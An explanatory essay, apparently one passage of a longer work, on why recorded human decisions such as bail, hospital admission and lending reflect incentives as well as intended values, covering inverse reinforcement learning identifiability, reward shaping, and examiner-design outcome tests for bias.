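# Recovering intended preferences from recorded human decisions shaped by institutional incentives

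## What a record of decisions contains, and whose values are wanted

Econometrics and machine learning share the problem of recovering intended preferences from decision records. A decision record is a log of cases: the facts someone entered, the decision, and any outcome that followed. Courts, banks, patent offices and hospitals keep such logs, and a developer can train an AI system on them to handle new cases as experienced people handled old ones. Intended preferences are the trade-offs the decisions are meant to reflect, such as how much gain in public safety justifies a given time in jail. But judges, loan officers and doctors also respond to how their institution pays, assesses, promotes and blames them. An incentive artifact is a pattern in the record that these pressures produce and the intended preferences would not. A system trained on the record learns the artifact too.

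Economists faced this problem long before anyone trained a neural network on court files. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) draw on decades of that work to warn, in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, that data on decisions almost never fully capture the decision-makers' aims or information.

### The bail judge

In the United States, an arrested person normally sees a judge within 24 to 48 hours. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as a location monitor, require money as security, or refuse release. Bail is a convenient case because it has few official aims. The main questions are whether the defendant will endanger the public and whether he will come back to court. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a judge at sentencing also weighs remorse, culpability and society's sense of just deserts.

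Suppose the judge has only two options, release and detention. Let p be the chance, as the judge predicts it, that the defendant will commit some misconduct if released. Let C be the cost of that misconduct to society, B the private cost to the judge of taking the blame for it, and D the cost of detention. Release then has an expected cost of p(C + B), while detention costs D for certain. The judge detains when

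p(C + B) > D, which is the same as p > D/(C + B).

The ratio D/(C + B) is the judge's decision threshold, the level of predicted risk at which the judge switches from release to detention. The units of D, C and B are arbitrary, since doubling all three leaves the ratio unchanged.

Now take two judges. Nobody blames the insulated judge for anything; the exposed judge faces newspapers and voters.

| | D | C | B | Threshold in the record | Threshold without blame |
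|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated judge | 3 | 15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exposed judge | 3 | 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If both judges see the same defendants and predict the same risks, they leave identical records, even though they want different policies. Suppose a defendant has a 25% chance of misconduct. By the exposed judge's own estimate of the harm to society, releasing him has an expected loss of 2.5, which is less than the loss of 3 from detaining him. Adding blame raises the expected loss from release to 3.75, so the judge jails him. The insulated judge also arrives at 3.75, but entirely out of concern for the public. The exposed judge jails defendants with risks between 0.20 and 0.30 only because of blame, and no column in the data records this. A model trained to imitate either judge learns to jail defendants whose risk is above 0.20.

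Kessler (2017), *I Set a Defendant Free And Got Blamed When He Raped Someone*, gives first-hand evidence of how realistic B is. Ronald Kessler, a retired judge from King County, Washington, describes releasing a man who was accused of failing to register as a sex offender and had no violent conviction in more than twenty years. A week later police arrested the man on suspicion of rape and kidnapping. The Seattle Times put Kessler's photograph next to the mugshot on its front page, online commenters called Kessler "vermin", and a representative of the jail officers' union urged local radio listeners to remember the crime at the next judicial election. Kessler told the newspaper that jailing everybody would be "the easy way out".

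*Fixing Bail* (Wiseman, 2016) describes such pressures more generally. Judges risk public scorn, and lost votes if they are elected, when a released defendant flees or offends, but they face almost no consequences for detaining someone needlessly. Wiseman adds that judges also don't bear the cost of detention, so they may undercount D. Detention at 0.20 could therefore also come from a judge who faces no blame and sets C at 10, but counts only 2 of the 3 units in D.

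People who work in the courts disagree about how much any of this affects decisions. The New York news outlet City Limits quotes a public defender who thinks judges set bail for fear of ending up on a tabloid's front page, and a court system spokesman who says judges overwhelmingly follow the law. Both have an interest in the view they give. Kessler's conduct fits the spokesman's view better, since a few weeks after the headline he released another man on the same charge, with the reporter sitting next to him on the bench. One judge's story shows that B exists, but not how large it usually is.

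### The parts of a decision

The formula separates values, beliefs and incentives. Values are C and D, the weights that the judge puts on harm to the public and on loss of liberty. Beliefs and information determine p. Incentives enter through B, and through any part of D that the judge can ignore because somebody else bears it.

In a record of decisions, a judge's beliefs can be mistaken for values as easily as fear of blame can. A judge with no fear of blame and an intended threshold of 0.30 might overestimate every defendant's risk by half. This judge would see a true risk of 0.20 as 0.30, and so would detain exactly the same people as the other two judges. Prediction errors are common enough that this could plausibly happen. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down their predictions of reoffending for 960 defendants in 1977–78. The correlation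 between those predictions and the defendants' actual behavior over the next twenty years was only about 0.2.

Judges see things that never reach the file. Kessler noticed that the defendant stayed in the courtroom after his lawyer warned him he might be jailed, when others in that position often slip away. A log of charges and prior convictions doesn't record that. It also shows later conduct only for defendants who were released.

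Some variation in recorded decisions comes from lapses in judgement rather than from values, beliefs or incentives. Ludwig and Mullainathan report a finding that Louisiana judges hand out sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team suffers an upset loss. Many departures from good judgement are systematic, so an analyst cannot treat them all as random noise and average them away. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that modelling them as unstructured error can lead to mistaken conclusions about what a person wants, and instead infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from sequences of actions in a small simulated world. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) adds that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. A judge whose released defendant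 commits a robbery may have thought robbery very harmful and misjudged the man.

### How incentives alter a record

Incentives most often change the decision threshold. Blame lowers the exposed judge's threshold for detention from 0.30 to 0.20, so the record shows more detention than the judge's view of the public good would support.

Incentives can also change the order in which a judge would jail defendants. The table gives every case the same B, but the press covers some defendants and not others. Suppose the blame is 5 for defendants with an old sex offence on file and zero for everyone else. The judge will then jail a defendant with such a record at a risk of 0.22 and release one with an unremarkable history at 0.28. No single risk threshold reproduces that pattern, and a model that copies it will treat the old conviction as a sign of more danger than it predicts.

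Effort is harder to see in the data. A judge who faces no penalty for a needless detention has little reason to spend time finding out whether a defendant has a job, or a relative who will drive him to court. Wiseman cites observations from Baltimore, where release hearings averaged one minute and 47 seconds without a lawyer and two minutes and 37 seconds with one. Heavy caseloads may explain most of that haste, but the resulting p is still based on little information, and the file looks the same as it would after a careful inquiry.

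Finally, incentives affect what people write down. In 2025 a man was charged with murder over a stabbing on a Charlotte commuter train, and critics faulted the magistrate who had released him seven months earlier on a written promise to appear (Washington Examiner, *Judge who released Charlotte light rail killer has history of addiction activism*). North Carolina then passed Iryna's Law. *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release* (Bromell, 2025) explains that an order releasing a defendant on a violent charge must now include written findings showing that the official considered criminal history and other listed factors. A magistrate who omits findings that a statute requires risks suspension and removal, though not removal for a first omission (North Carolina General Assembly, *H307*, 2025). The penalty for omitting findings applies however the release turns out, so magistrates have a personal reason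 to write that they weighed a defendant's history, whether or not it influenced them. The pretrial rules cover anyone whose release conditions come up on or after 1 December 2025 (UNC School of Government, 2026), so a developer who pools North Carolina files from before and after that date combines records written under two sets of rules.

### Whose values

Removing the effect of blame from the exposed judge's record would give 0.30, the policy this judge would choose freely. That may not be the right number to recover, because "intended" can refer to the decision-maker's own values, the institution's stated mission, or the values of the people the decisions affect.

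One argument for using the decision-maker's values rests on expertise and conscience. Kessler saw himself as following the constitutional presumption of release when he could have taken an easier course, and someone who admires that might want a system that decides as he would if no newspaper were covering his decisions. But other judges would set C and D differently, and nobody elected or appointed judges to apply their own trade-off between liberty and safety.

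The institution's mission looks more legitimate, and bail statutes do state one. Many direct judges to detain only if no other condition will protect the public or secure the defendant's return, but they give no numerical threshold. The American legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson observe in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that constitutional doctrine allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty, without specifying how to balance them. Even the content of C varies from place to place: New York law focuses the risk assessment on failure to appear in court, while other states include new crimes. When a jurisdiction adopts a risk-prediction tool, somebody has to fill the gap by choosing a cut-off. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this a normative policy judgement and note that the people who build the tool sometimes make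 it alone. It is also somewhat unclear who the institution answers to. Wiseman treats the legislature as the judge's principal, the party on whose behalf the judge acts, but concedes in a footnote that the true principal is the public.

To learn the values of the people affected, Stevenson and Mayson ran a survey that asked respondents to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime, imagining themselves in both positions. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. In the bail formula, D therefore equals C when someone is detained for a month to prevent an aggravated assault. If blame is left out of the calculation, the threshold is 1, so only certainty that the person would commit the assault would justify the detention. Halving the detention halves D, so *Virtually No One is Dangerous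 Enough to Justify Jail*, the pair's summary for a general audience in The Appeal, suggests that two weeks in jail might be justified for someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time. Existing tools don't identify anyone with a risk that high. In the highest-risk group of one widely used tool, about 2.5% are rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence.

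These answers deserve some weight because nearly a third of the sample said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, another third reported a crime against themselves or a loved one, and the medians in both groups were almost the same as the overall figures. However, the method counts only the harm to the detainee and to the direct victim. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) also includes job loss from detention, and notes that release can drain court resources, weaken deterrence when fugitives escape, and spread fear in a community. Stevenson and Mayson expect such indirect harms to arise from both detention and release, and not to change their main result. They also acknowledge two moral positions that a median cannot settle. Some people think an arrested person's welfare should count for less than a victim's, and others think the state may never jail a responsible adult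 just to prevent a future crime, in which case there is no threshold.

So a record that shows 0.20 could be compared with a target of 0.30, a statute with no number in it, or a survey that suggests a value close to 1. The choice of target also affects what counts as an artifact. Fear of voters distorts how a judge's decisions reflect the judge's private values, but if the target is the public's values, some of the effect of that fear may reflect them.

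### Imitating decisions and inferring aims

A developer can use the judge's files for imitation learning or inverse reinforcement learning. Imitation learning (behavioural cloning) fits a rule that goes from the facts of a case to the decision. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this does not require assuming the decisions were good. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function, a numerical score for actions and situations, under which the observed behaviour would be a sensible way to score well. Structural econometrics infers the preferences of consumers, workers or officials in much the same way.

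The extra work is useful when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data could not directly show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what car owners wanted, then computed how they would behave under untried tax rates. The equivalent at the bail court would be a reform that protects judges from blame. The insulated judge would stay at 0.20 and the exposed judge would move to 0.30, but an imitator trained on the old files would predict 0.20 for both.

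Imitating recorded decisions is enough for some purposes. A defence lawyer who wants to know what the court will do tomorrow needs only a good imitator of the court. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that when engineers infer a reward only to aid imitation, it hardly matters whether the reward matches the demonstrator's true intentions. The match matters a great deal when the goal is to learn those intentions.

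The two jobs are easy to confuse because the usual test of a model doesn't distinguish them. Developers hold back some of the cases, have the model predict the decisions, and count the matches. A model that imitates the exposed judge could score perfectly while reproducing every detention that blame caused. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with baseball. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone that umpires actually call is a shorter, wider, irregular oval. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval, and training it on more calls would only make it reproduce the oval more precisely. Kleinberg and colleagues focus mainly on fatigue, bias and inattention rather than incentives, and they acknowledge that there is less direct evidence of harm from automated expertise than from social media feeds. Their argument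 still applies to blame, because blame also leads experts to act differently from how they think they should.

Their remedy is to model how a state of mind produces behaviour, then use the model to infer the state of mind from the behaviour. The inference depends on that model being right. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms in the field assume either that people choose optimally or that they depart from the optimum in one of two simple, mathematically convenient ways. Applied to the exposed judge, such an algorithm could correctly estimate that misconduct weighs five times as much as detention in the judge's decisions, 15 against 3, but it could not identify the 5 of those 15 that came from fear of the front page.

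## Why choices alone do not reveal values: the identification results

Separating out the blame included in the exposed judge's 15 is a problem of identification. Data identify a quantity if, under stated assumptions, an unlimited amount of data would determine its value uniquely. More files help when the sample is too small, but not when even infinitely many would leave the quantity undetermined. Economists and machine-learning researchers have both proved results about when behaviour identifies a reward function. In their August 2026 survey of the two fields, Rawat and Rust show that both reached nearly the same mathematics by separate routes.

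### The softmax choice rule

Both fields model decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker is in a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a hospital doctor can admit a patient or send the patient home. The state includes the patient's condition and the number of free beds, and admitting someone today leaves fewer beds for tomorrow.

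The total value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of being in state s′. A perfectly predictable doctor would always take the action with the higher Q. Real doctors make different choices when the recorded facts are the same, and the softmax rule allows for this:

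π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, the sum runs over all available actions, and value is measured in units of the noise in the choices. V(s) is the logarithm of the denominator, so the rule can be written as π = exp(Q − V).

Economists derive the rule by supposing that the doctor sees something the file omits, such as how ill the patient looks, and treating this as a random shock with a particular distribution. Machine-learning researchers derive the same rule from an agent that values randomness in its behaviour, though Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would value such randomness.

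### What the probabilities leave open

Dividing one choice probability by another removes everything the two have in common:

log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

If the doctor admits 27% of patients of a given kind, the log ratio of admissions to discharges is about −1, so admitting is worth 1 less than sending the patient home. Both values could be 100 higher and the record would look the same.

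*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how much information about rewards is missing from recorded choices. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the record supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n degrees of freedom remain. For example, with 1,000 kinds of case and two options, the analyst must work out 2,000 rewards from 1,000 independent probabilities.

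That count already assumes that the analyst knows the discount factor and the doctor's beliefs about what each action leads to. Economists often fill in the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. A judge who overestimates every risk by half violates that assumption. Occasionally the reward is easier to know than the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. They used the direction of serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

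One reward function always fits the record perfectly. The analyst takes the logarithm of each observed probability, log π(a|s), and calls it the reward. To see why this works, suppose that the future is worth nothing, so that Q equals log π. The exponentials in the softmax rule are then the observed probabilities themselves. They add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so V really is zero in every state and the rule returns the observed behaviour exactly. But the true reward satisfies

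log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s).

The trivial estimate therefore mixes the reward for an action with the doctor's concern about where the action leads. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods also implicitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator.

### Reward shaping

The trivial estimate belongs to an infinite family. Choose any number h(s) for each state and define

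r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s).

Machine-learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping. In effect, the doctor gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over a long run of cases the bonuses cancel, except for the one attached to the starting state, which no choice can affect. V(s) and the Q of every action in that state fall by h(s), so the differences between actions stay the same. Setting h equal to V gives the reward log π. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a softmax decision-maker in a fixed environment, each assignment of values to the states has exactly one matching reward. The family therefore contains every reward that fits, and the n state values are the n free numbers.

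The members of the family no longer predict the same choices when the environment changes. Suppose the doctor gets 2 more in immediate reward from admitting a certain kind of patient than from sending them home, but taking the last bed reduces future value by 3. The net difference is −1, which gives the 27%. The trivial estimate treats the whole −1 as dislike of admitting. Now suppose the hospital opens an overflow ward, so admitting a patient no longer affects tomorrow's beds.

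| | Immediate reward from admitting | Future cost of the bed | Admissions before | Admissions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 3 | 27% | 88% |
| Trivial estimate | −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |

With log π as the reward, V stays at zero whatever the transition probabilities are, so the estimate predicts unchanged behaviour after any reform of this kind, just as a model that only imitated the recorded decisions would. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of forecasting models that do not account for how policy changes alter people's decision rules.

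### Values and incentives in the same reward

Suppose the analyst has somehow found the true r. It is still a sum:

r(s,a) = u(s,a) + b(s,a),

where u is the intended preference, in this case the doctor's own view of what is good for patients, and b is whatever the hospital adds through pay, praise or blame. Add any function g(s,a) to u and subtract it from b. The sum is the same, and so is every choice probability, with or without the overflow ward. Shaping leaves one free number for each state, while this split leaves one for each combination of state and action. Of the doctor's 2 units for admitting, 0.5 could be concern for the patient and 1.5 a fee, or the other way round.

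For many decision records, separating intended preferences from incentives is a bigger problem than reward shaping. Releasing one defendant, for example, barely affects which defendant comes next. When a decision has little effect on later cases, the future terms drop out, and the log ratio of the two actions' probabilities gives the difference in their rewards. Shaping then hardly matters, but the difference still includes the incentive.

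Analysts often get a unique reward by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, for instance that it is zero. This supplies the n missing numbers. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what happens after a change. They describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, where it is credible that a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story. Discharging a patient is different, because the patient may collapse and sue. If fear of a lawsuit lowers the reward for discharge by 1.5, an analyst who sets that reward to zero will overestimate the reward for admission by 1.5, and could easily mistake the excess for concern for the patient.

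### When the decision-maker also makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the doctor chooses well apart from random noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, drops that assumption. The paper divides a person into a reward and a planner. The planner is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, and it contains all the person's biases. The observer knows the behaviour perfectly and wants to infer the reward and the planner.

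If the planner is unknown, any reward fits the observed behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out all such contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A doctor, for example, might want nothing and have a planner that just outputs the observed behaviour. Or the doctor might get a reward of 1 for doing whatever the doctor in fact does, and maximise it at every step. Or the reward might be −1 for the same actions, with a planner that always seeks the lowest reward.

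Adding one instruction, "run the planner on the reward", turns any explanation that fits the behaviour into a program that generates it. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The absurd explanations are only a few instructions longer than that program, so they are close to the minimum length.

A further problem is that behaviour stays the same if the reward's sign is reversed and the planner reverses it back. On this measure, a model of a doctor who tries to save patients and sometimes fails is about as complex as a model of one who tries to kill them and nearly always fails.

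Program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection and limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as adding a minus sign take little code. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including how much more an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and their judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

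An incentive artifact fits this scheme. An analyst can describe a doctor's extra admissions as a sensible response to a fee, or as the bias of a doctor who cares only about patients. Watching the doctor in more settings may not settle which description is right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. These are judgements about which rewards are plausible and what counts as reasoning well. In a hospital, the analyst can look up the fee schedule, which helps, but it is evidence from outside the record of choices.

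### When the assumed model is wrong

Most researchers assume a planner, such as the softmax rule, and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how close it has to be. If the model is exactly right and the analyst uses the reward only in the environment it came from, softmax behaviour is enough to rank all policies (complete rules for choosing in each state) correctly, and shaping does not change the ranking.

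How much a wrong model matters depends on what the analyst needs. If the analyst needs to rank all policies correctly, the softmax models can be wrong only about how noisy the choices are. If the analyst needs only the best policy, a common softmax model called Boltzmann rationality works as long as the decision-maker takes the best action more often than any other. An incentive can violate even this weaker condition. Suppose the analyst assumes that the doctor's choices reflect u when they actually reflect u + b. When the fee makes admission the better choice under u + b but not under u, the doctor will usually admit the patient, and the analyst will infer that admission is the intended policy.

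Mistakes about beliefs can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. If the transition probabilities the analyst assumes differ at all from those behind the behaviour, the analyst cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which two rewards are almost unrelated. These are worst cases and don't show that a typical error is that large. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a more accurate model of behaviour led to a smaller error in the reward.

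### What analysts can recover, and at what price

Uncertainty about the facts of a case helps reveal the decision-maker's preferences. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study yes-or-no decisions with a correct answer that the decision-maker can't be sure of, such as whether to treat an emergency patient for a heart attack. Each of the four combinations of decision and truth has its own loss, but Laidlaw and Russell prove that these losses affect the choice only through one number, the decision threshold c. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor with a c of 0.2 regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

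If every test were conclusive, all competent doctors would treat the same patients, and their decisions would fit any value of c between 0 and 1. Doubtful cases reveal c because it is the threshold at which decisions switch. To find c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to observe log(2/δ)/(dε) decisions, where d is the density of cases near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then d is 1, and 185 decisions locate c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. The method also works for a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, if the doctor makes the best use of them. With more data and a further technical condition, it works even if the analyst doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses.

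In return, the analyst must know each patient's true probability of a heart attack and assume that the doctor minimises expected loss. The estimate also includes the effect of the incentive. For the bail judge, c equals D/(C + B), so a few hundred files could be enough to estimate the 0.20 precisely without revealing how much of it is due to blame. Laidlaw and Russell suggest testing fairness by comparing c across groups, such as insured and uninsured patients. A gap would show that something besides the medical stakes affects the threshold, but the cause could just as easily be the hospital's billing as the doctor's prejudice.

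Observing people in different environments can remove the ambiguity due to shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their behaviour together determines the reward up to a constant. Each environment allows its own family of rewards, and the true reward must belong to both families. Equating them gives nk equations for the 2n unknown state values. The doctor's jump from 27% to 88% is such evidence because it separates the 2 for admitting from the 3 for the lost bed. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to any number of experts and gives a case where identification fails because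 the state includes exogenous variables, such as a patient's age, which the decision-maker does not influence.

The two-environment theorem requires both agents to have the same reward, including incentives. If both wards pay the same fee for an admission, the recovered 2 still contains the fee. If only one of them pays it, the rewards differ and the theorem does not apply. Real changes in incentives are still useful because they alter b and may leave u unchanged.

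Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, come closer to varying the incentive. They study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. In some games, a leader who keeps to one policy can't learn enough to choose well, however many responses the leader sees. Their algorithm therefore tries different policies, and they test it on a wildlife-protection problem with rangers and poachers. A hospital that audits 30% of admissions every year is like a leader who never changes policy. If doctors don't know which cases the hospital will audit, their choices reveal only an average of what admitting is worth with an audit and without one. Varying the audit rate could separate the two values, but the value without an audit would still include the fee and any other incentive that doesn't depend on audits.

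Some counterfactuals, meaning predictions about behaviour under changed conditions, do not require a unique reward. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who show that these predictions are the same for every reward that fits the record. The shaping formula gives an example. If a reform adds a known amount to the reward for an action and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, it adds the same amount to every reward in the family, so they all still predict the same behaviour.

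Abolishing an incentive is a reform of this kind if the analyst knows b. In the hospital with the overflow ward, suppose the fee accounts for 1.5 of the 2 units. Without it, admissions would fall from 88% to 62%, the rate that the doctor's own view of the patients' good would produce. But this calculation needs b in the same units as the rest of the reward. A fee schedule gives b in dollars and does not show how much weight the doctor gives a dollar relative to a patient's health, and there is no schedule at all for blame.

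## Random assignment to lenient and strict decision-makers

Many courts assign cases almost at random among several bail judges. If one judge releases more people than a colleague who sees the same mix of defendants, the extra releases show what happens when the decision threshold moves. Studies that use such differences as a natural experiment are called examiner designs. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, also mention doctors, patent examiners, child welfare investigators and loan officers, so the method could apply to many of the decision records a developer might want to use.

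### From two release rates to a threshold

Suppose a court randomly sends 1,000 defendants to a strict judge and another 1,000 to a lenient one. A release counts as a failure if the defendant misses court or commits a new offence.

| | Released | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Lenient judge | 700 | 80 | 11.4% |
| Difference | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Because the two groups are alike, the lenient judge's group should include about 600 people whom the strict judge would also have released, and about 60 of them should fail. The remaining 100 releases are the marginal cases, defendants whom the lenient judge releases and the strict judge would jail. They account for the other 20 failures, so their failure rate is 20%, about twice either judge's average. Per defendant assigned, the calculation is

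marginal failure rate = (0.08 − 0.06) / (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.20.

Economists call this ratio an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is the judge's leniency, which affects a defendant's chance of release but is unrelated to the defendant's risk. The ratio counts everyone the judge saw, including jailed defendants, who cannot fail, so the analyst doesn't need to guess what they would have done if released.

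If each judge releases everyone below a certain level of risk, the marginal defendants are too risky for the strict judge but acceptable to the lenient one, so their average risk of 20% must lie between the two judges' thresholds. With many judges whose release rates are close together, an analyst can compare each judge with the next most lenient and estimate the threshold at each level of leniency. The average failure rates of 10% and 11.4% would understate the thresholds, since most released defendants are well below them.

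The 0.20 is an estimate of D/(C + B), so it does not separate the harm to society (C) from the blame (B). Marginal defendants would fail 20% of the time for both the insulated judge and the exposed judge.

With 1,000 defendants per judge, the 95% confidence interval for even the combined figure runs from about −2% to 42%. Narrowing that to 2 percentage points either way would take more than 120,000 per judge. Laidlaw and Russell needed only 185 decisions for similar precision because they assumed the analyst knew every patient's true risk. Here the analyst has to learn the risk from a small number of failures.

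### The leniency score and its assumptions

In a court with many judges, analysts give each defendant a leave-one-out leniency score, which is the share of the judge's *other* cases that ended in release. If a judge released three of five defendants, the score is two out of four, or 50%, for each released defendant and three out of four, or 75%, for each jailed one. Including the defendant's own case would make a judge who happened to see a very safe defendant look more lenient because of that defendant, and the score would then be related to the risk it is supposed to be independent of.

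The ratio equals the failure rate of marginal cases only if four assumptions hold. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) applies the design to Philadelphia and Miami, and its checks show what each assumption requires.

Relevance means that the judge affects the defendant's chance of release. After adjusting for when and where each case was heard, Arnold and colleagues found a 53.6-percentage-point gap between the least and most lenient judges, in a sample where 69.8% of defendants were released. A defendant whose judge scored 10 points higher on leniency was only 3.9 points more likely to be released, probably because the scores are noisy. This noise shrinks the differences in releases and in failures by the same proportion, so it cancels out of their ratio.

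Independence means that lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants. Philadelphia rotated its judges through morning, afternoon and night shifts. In Miami, assignment was nearly random only at weekends, so Arnold and colleagues dropped the weekday cases. They then compared judges who worked in the same court and period. White defendants with a prior offence in the past year were 16.8 percentage points less likely to be released, but lenient judges were no more likely than strict ones to receive defendants with safer histories.

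The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the judge affects failures only through the release decision. A lenient judge who also gave defendants a stern lecture about returning to court would violate it. Arnold and colleagues call it "fundamentally untestable" but consider it reasonable because bail judges handle only the bail decision and the study follows defendants only until their cases end.

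Monotonicity means that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. Suppose instead that the lenient judge releases 150 people whom the strict judge would jail, and jails 50 whom the strict judge would release, perhaps because the two disagree about drug charges. If 24 of the 150 fail, and 4 of the 50 would have failed under the strict judge, the lenient judge still has 100 more releases and 20 more failures. The ratio is still 20%, but it no longer matches the failure rate of either group, which is 16% for the 150 and 8% for the 50.

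### Comparing marginal cases across groups

The economist Gary Becker proposed using results to detect prejudice. An outcome test does this by comparing the results of marginal cases across groups. If a judge jails Black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants, then among the defendants the judge only just releases, Black defendants should fail less often than white defendants.

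Simpler versions compare everyone who received the favourable decision. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use lending to illustrate the infra-marginality problem. Minority borrowers can repay more often than white borrowers even when the bank treats everyone alike, because most borrowers are not close to the threshold. A higher repayment rate is therefore not enough to show that the bank lends only to exceptionally well-qualified minority applicants.

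Suppose a bail judge releases everyone with a risk below 20%. Of the white defendants he releases, half have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 18%, for an average of 10%. Of the Black defendants he releases, four in five have a risk of 2% and one in five has a risk of 18%, for an average of 5.2%. By these averages, he appears stricter with Black defendants, although he uses the same threshold for both groups. With other mixtures of risk, the averages could hide a real difference in thresholds.

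Arnold and colleagues used the examiner design to compare marginal defendants. Their data cover 162,836 cases and seven judges in Philadelphia from 2010 to 2014, and 93,417 cases and 170 judges in Miami from 2006 to 2014. The main outcome was a new arrest before the case ended. They calculated each judge's leniency separately for Black and white defendants, so a judge could be lenient with one group and strict with the other without violating monotonicity.

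Marginal white defendants had a rearrest rate of 23.6%, against 1.4% for marginal Black defendants. The gap of 22.2 percentage points has a p-value of 0.027, which implies a 95% confidence interval from under 3 points to about 42. A second method, which gives each judge equal weight but requires more assumptions about how risk changes with leniency, gave a gap of 23.1 points. Among all released defendants, Black defendants had a rearrest rate 1.9 points higher than white defendants, so a test based on averages would have suggested bias against white defendants.

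Most of the evidence comes from Miami, where judges sat in bail court only one or two weekends a year. The gap there was about 25 points overall and about 49 points among less experienced judges. Arnold and colleagues found no statistically significant gap among Philadelphia's full-time bail judges or Miami's more experienced ones. They take this as a sign of mistaken stereotypes, which experience might correct, rather than hostility, which they see no reason to expect would fade. Black and white judges also showed similar bias. However, the differences between cities and between levels of experience could be due to chance, since none was significant at the 5% level.

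The size of the gap also suggests mistakes. If these rearrest rates were thresholds for release, 23.6% would mean that judges consider one rearrest about four times as bad as one detention, and the 1.4% for Black defendants would mean about 70 times as bad. Probably few judges hold that second view. Arnold and colleagues also found that marginal Black defendants were less risky than the average released Black defendant. If judges ranked people correctly by risk and released them up to a threshold, the marginal ones would be the riskiest of those released. The estimate for Black defendants is imprecise, but if taken at face value, it indicates that judges disagreed mostly about fairly safe people while agreeing to release riskier ones. A developer should not treat 1.4% as anyone's considered trade-off between safety and liberty.

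### What a failed outcome test means

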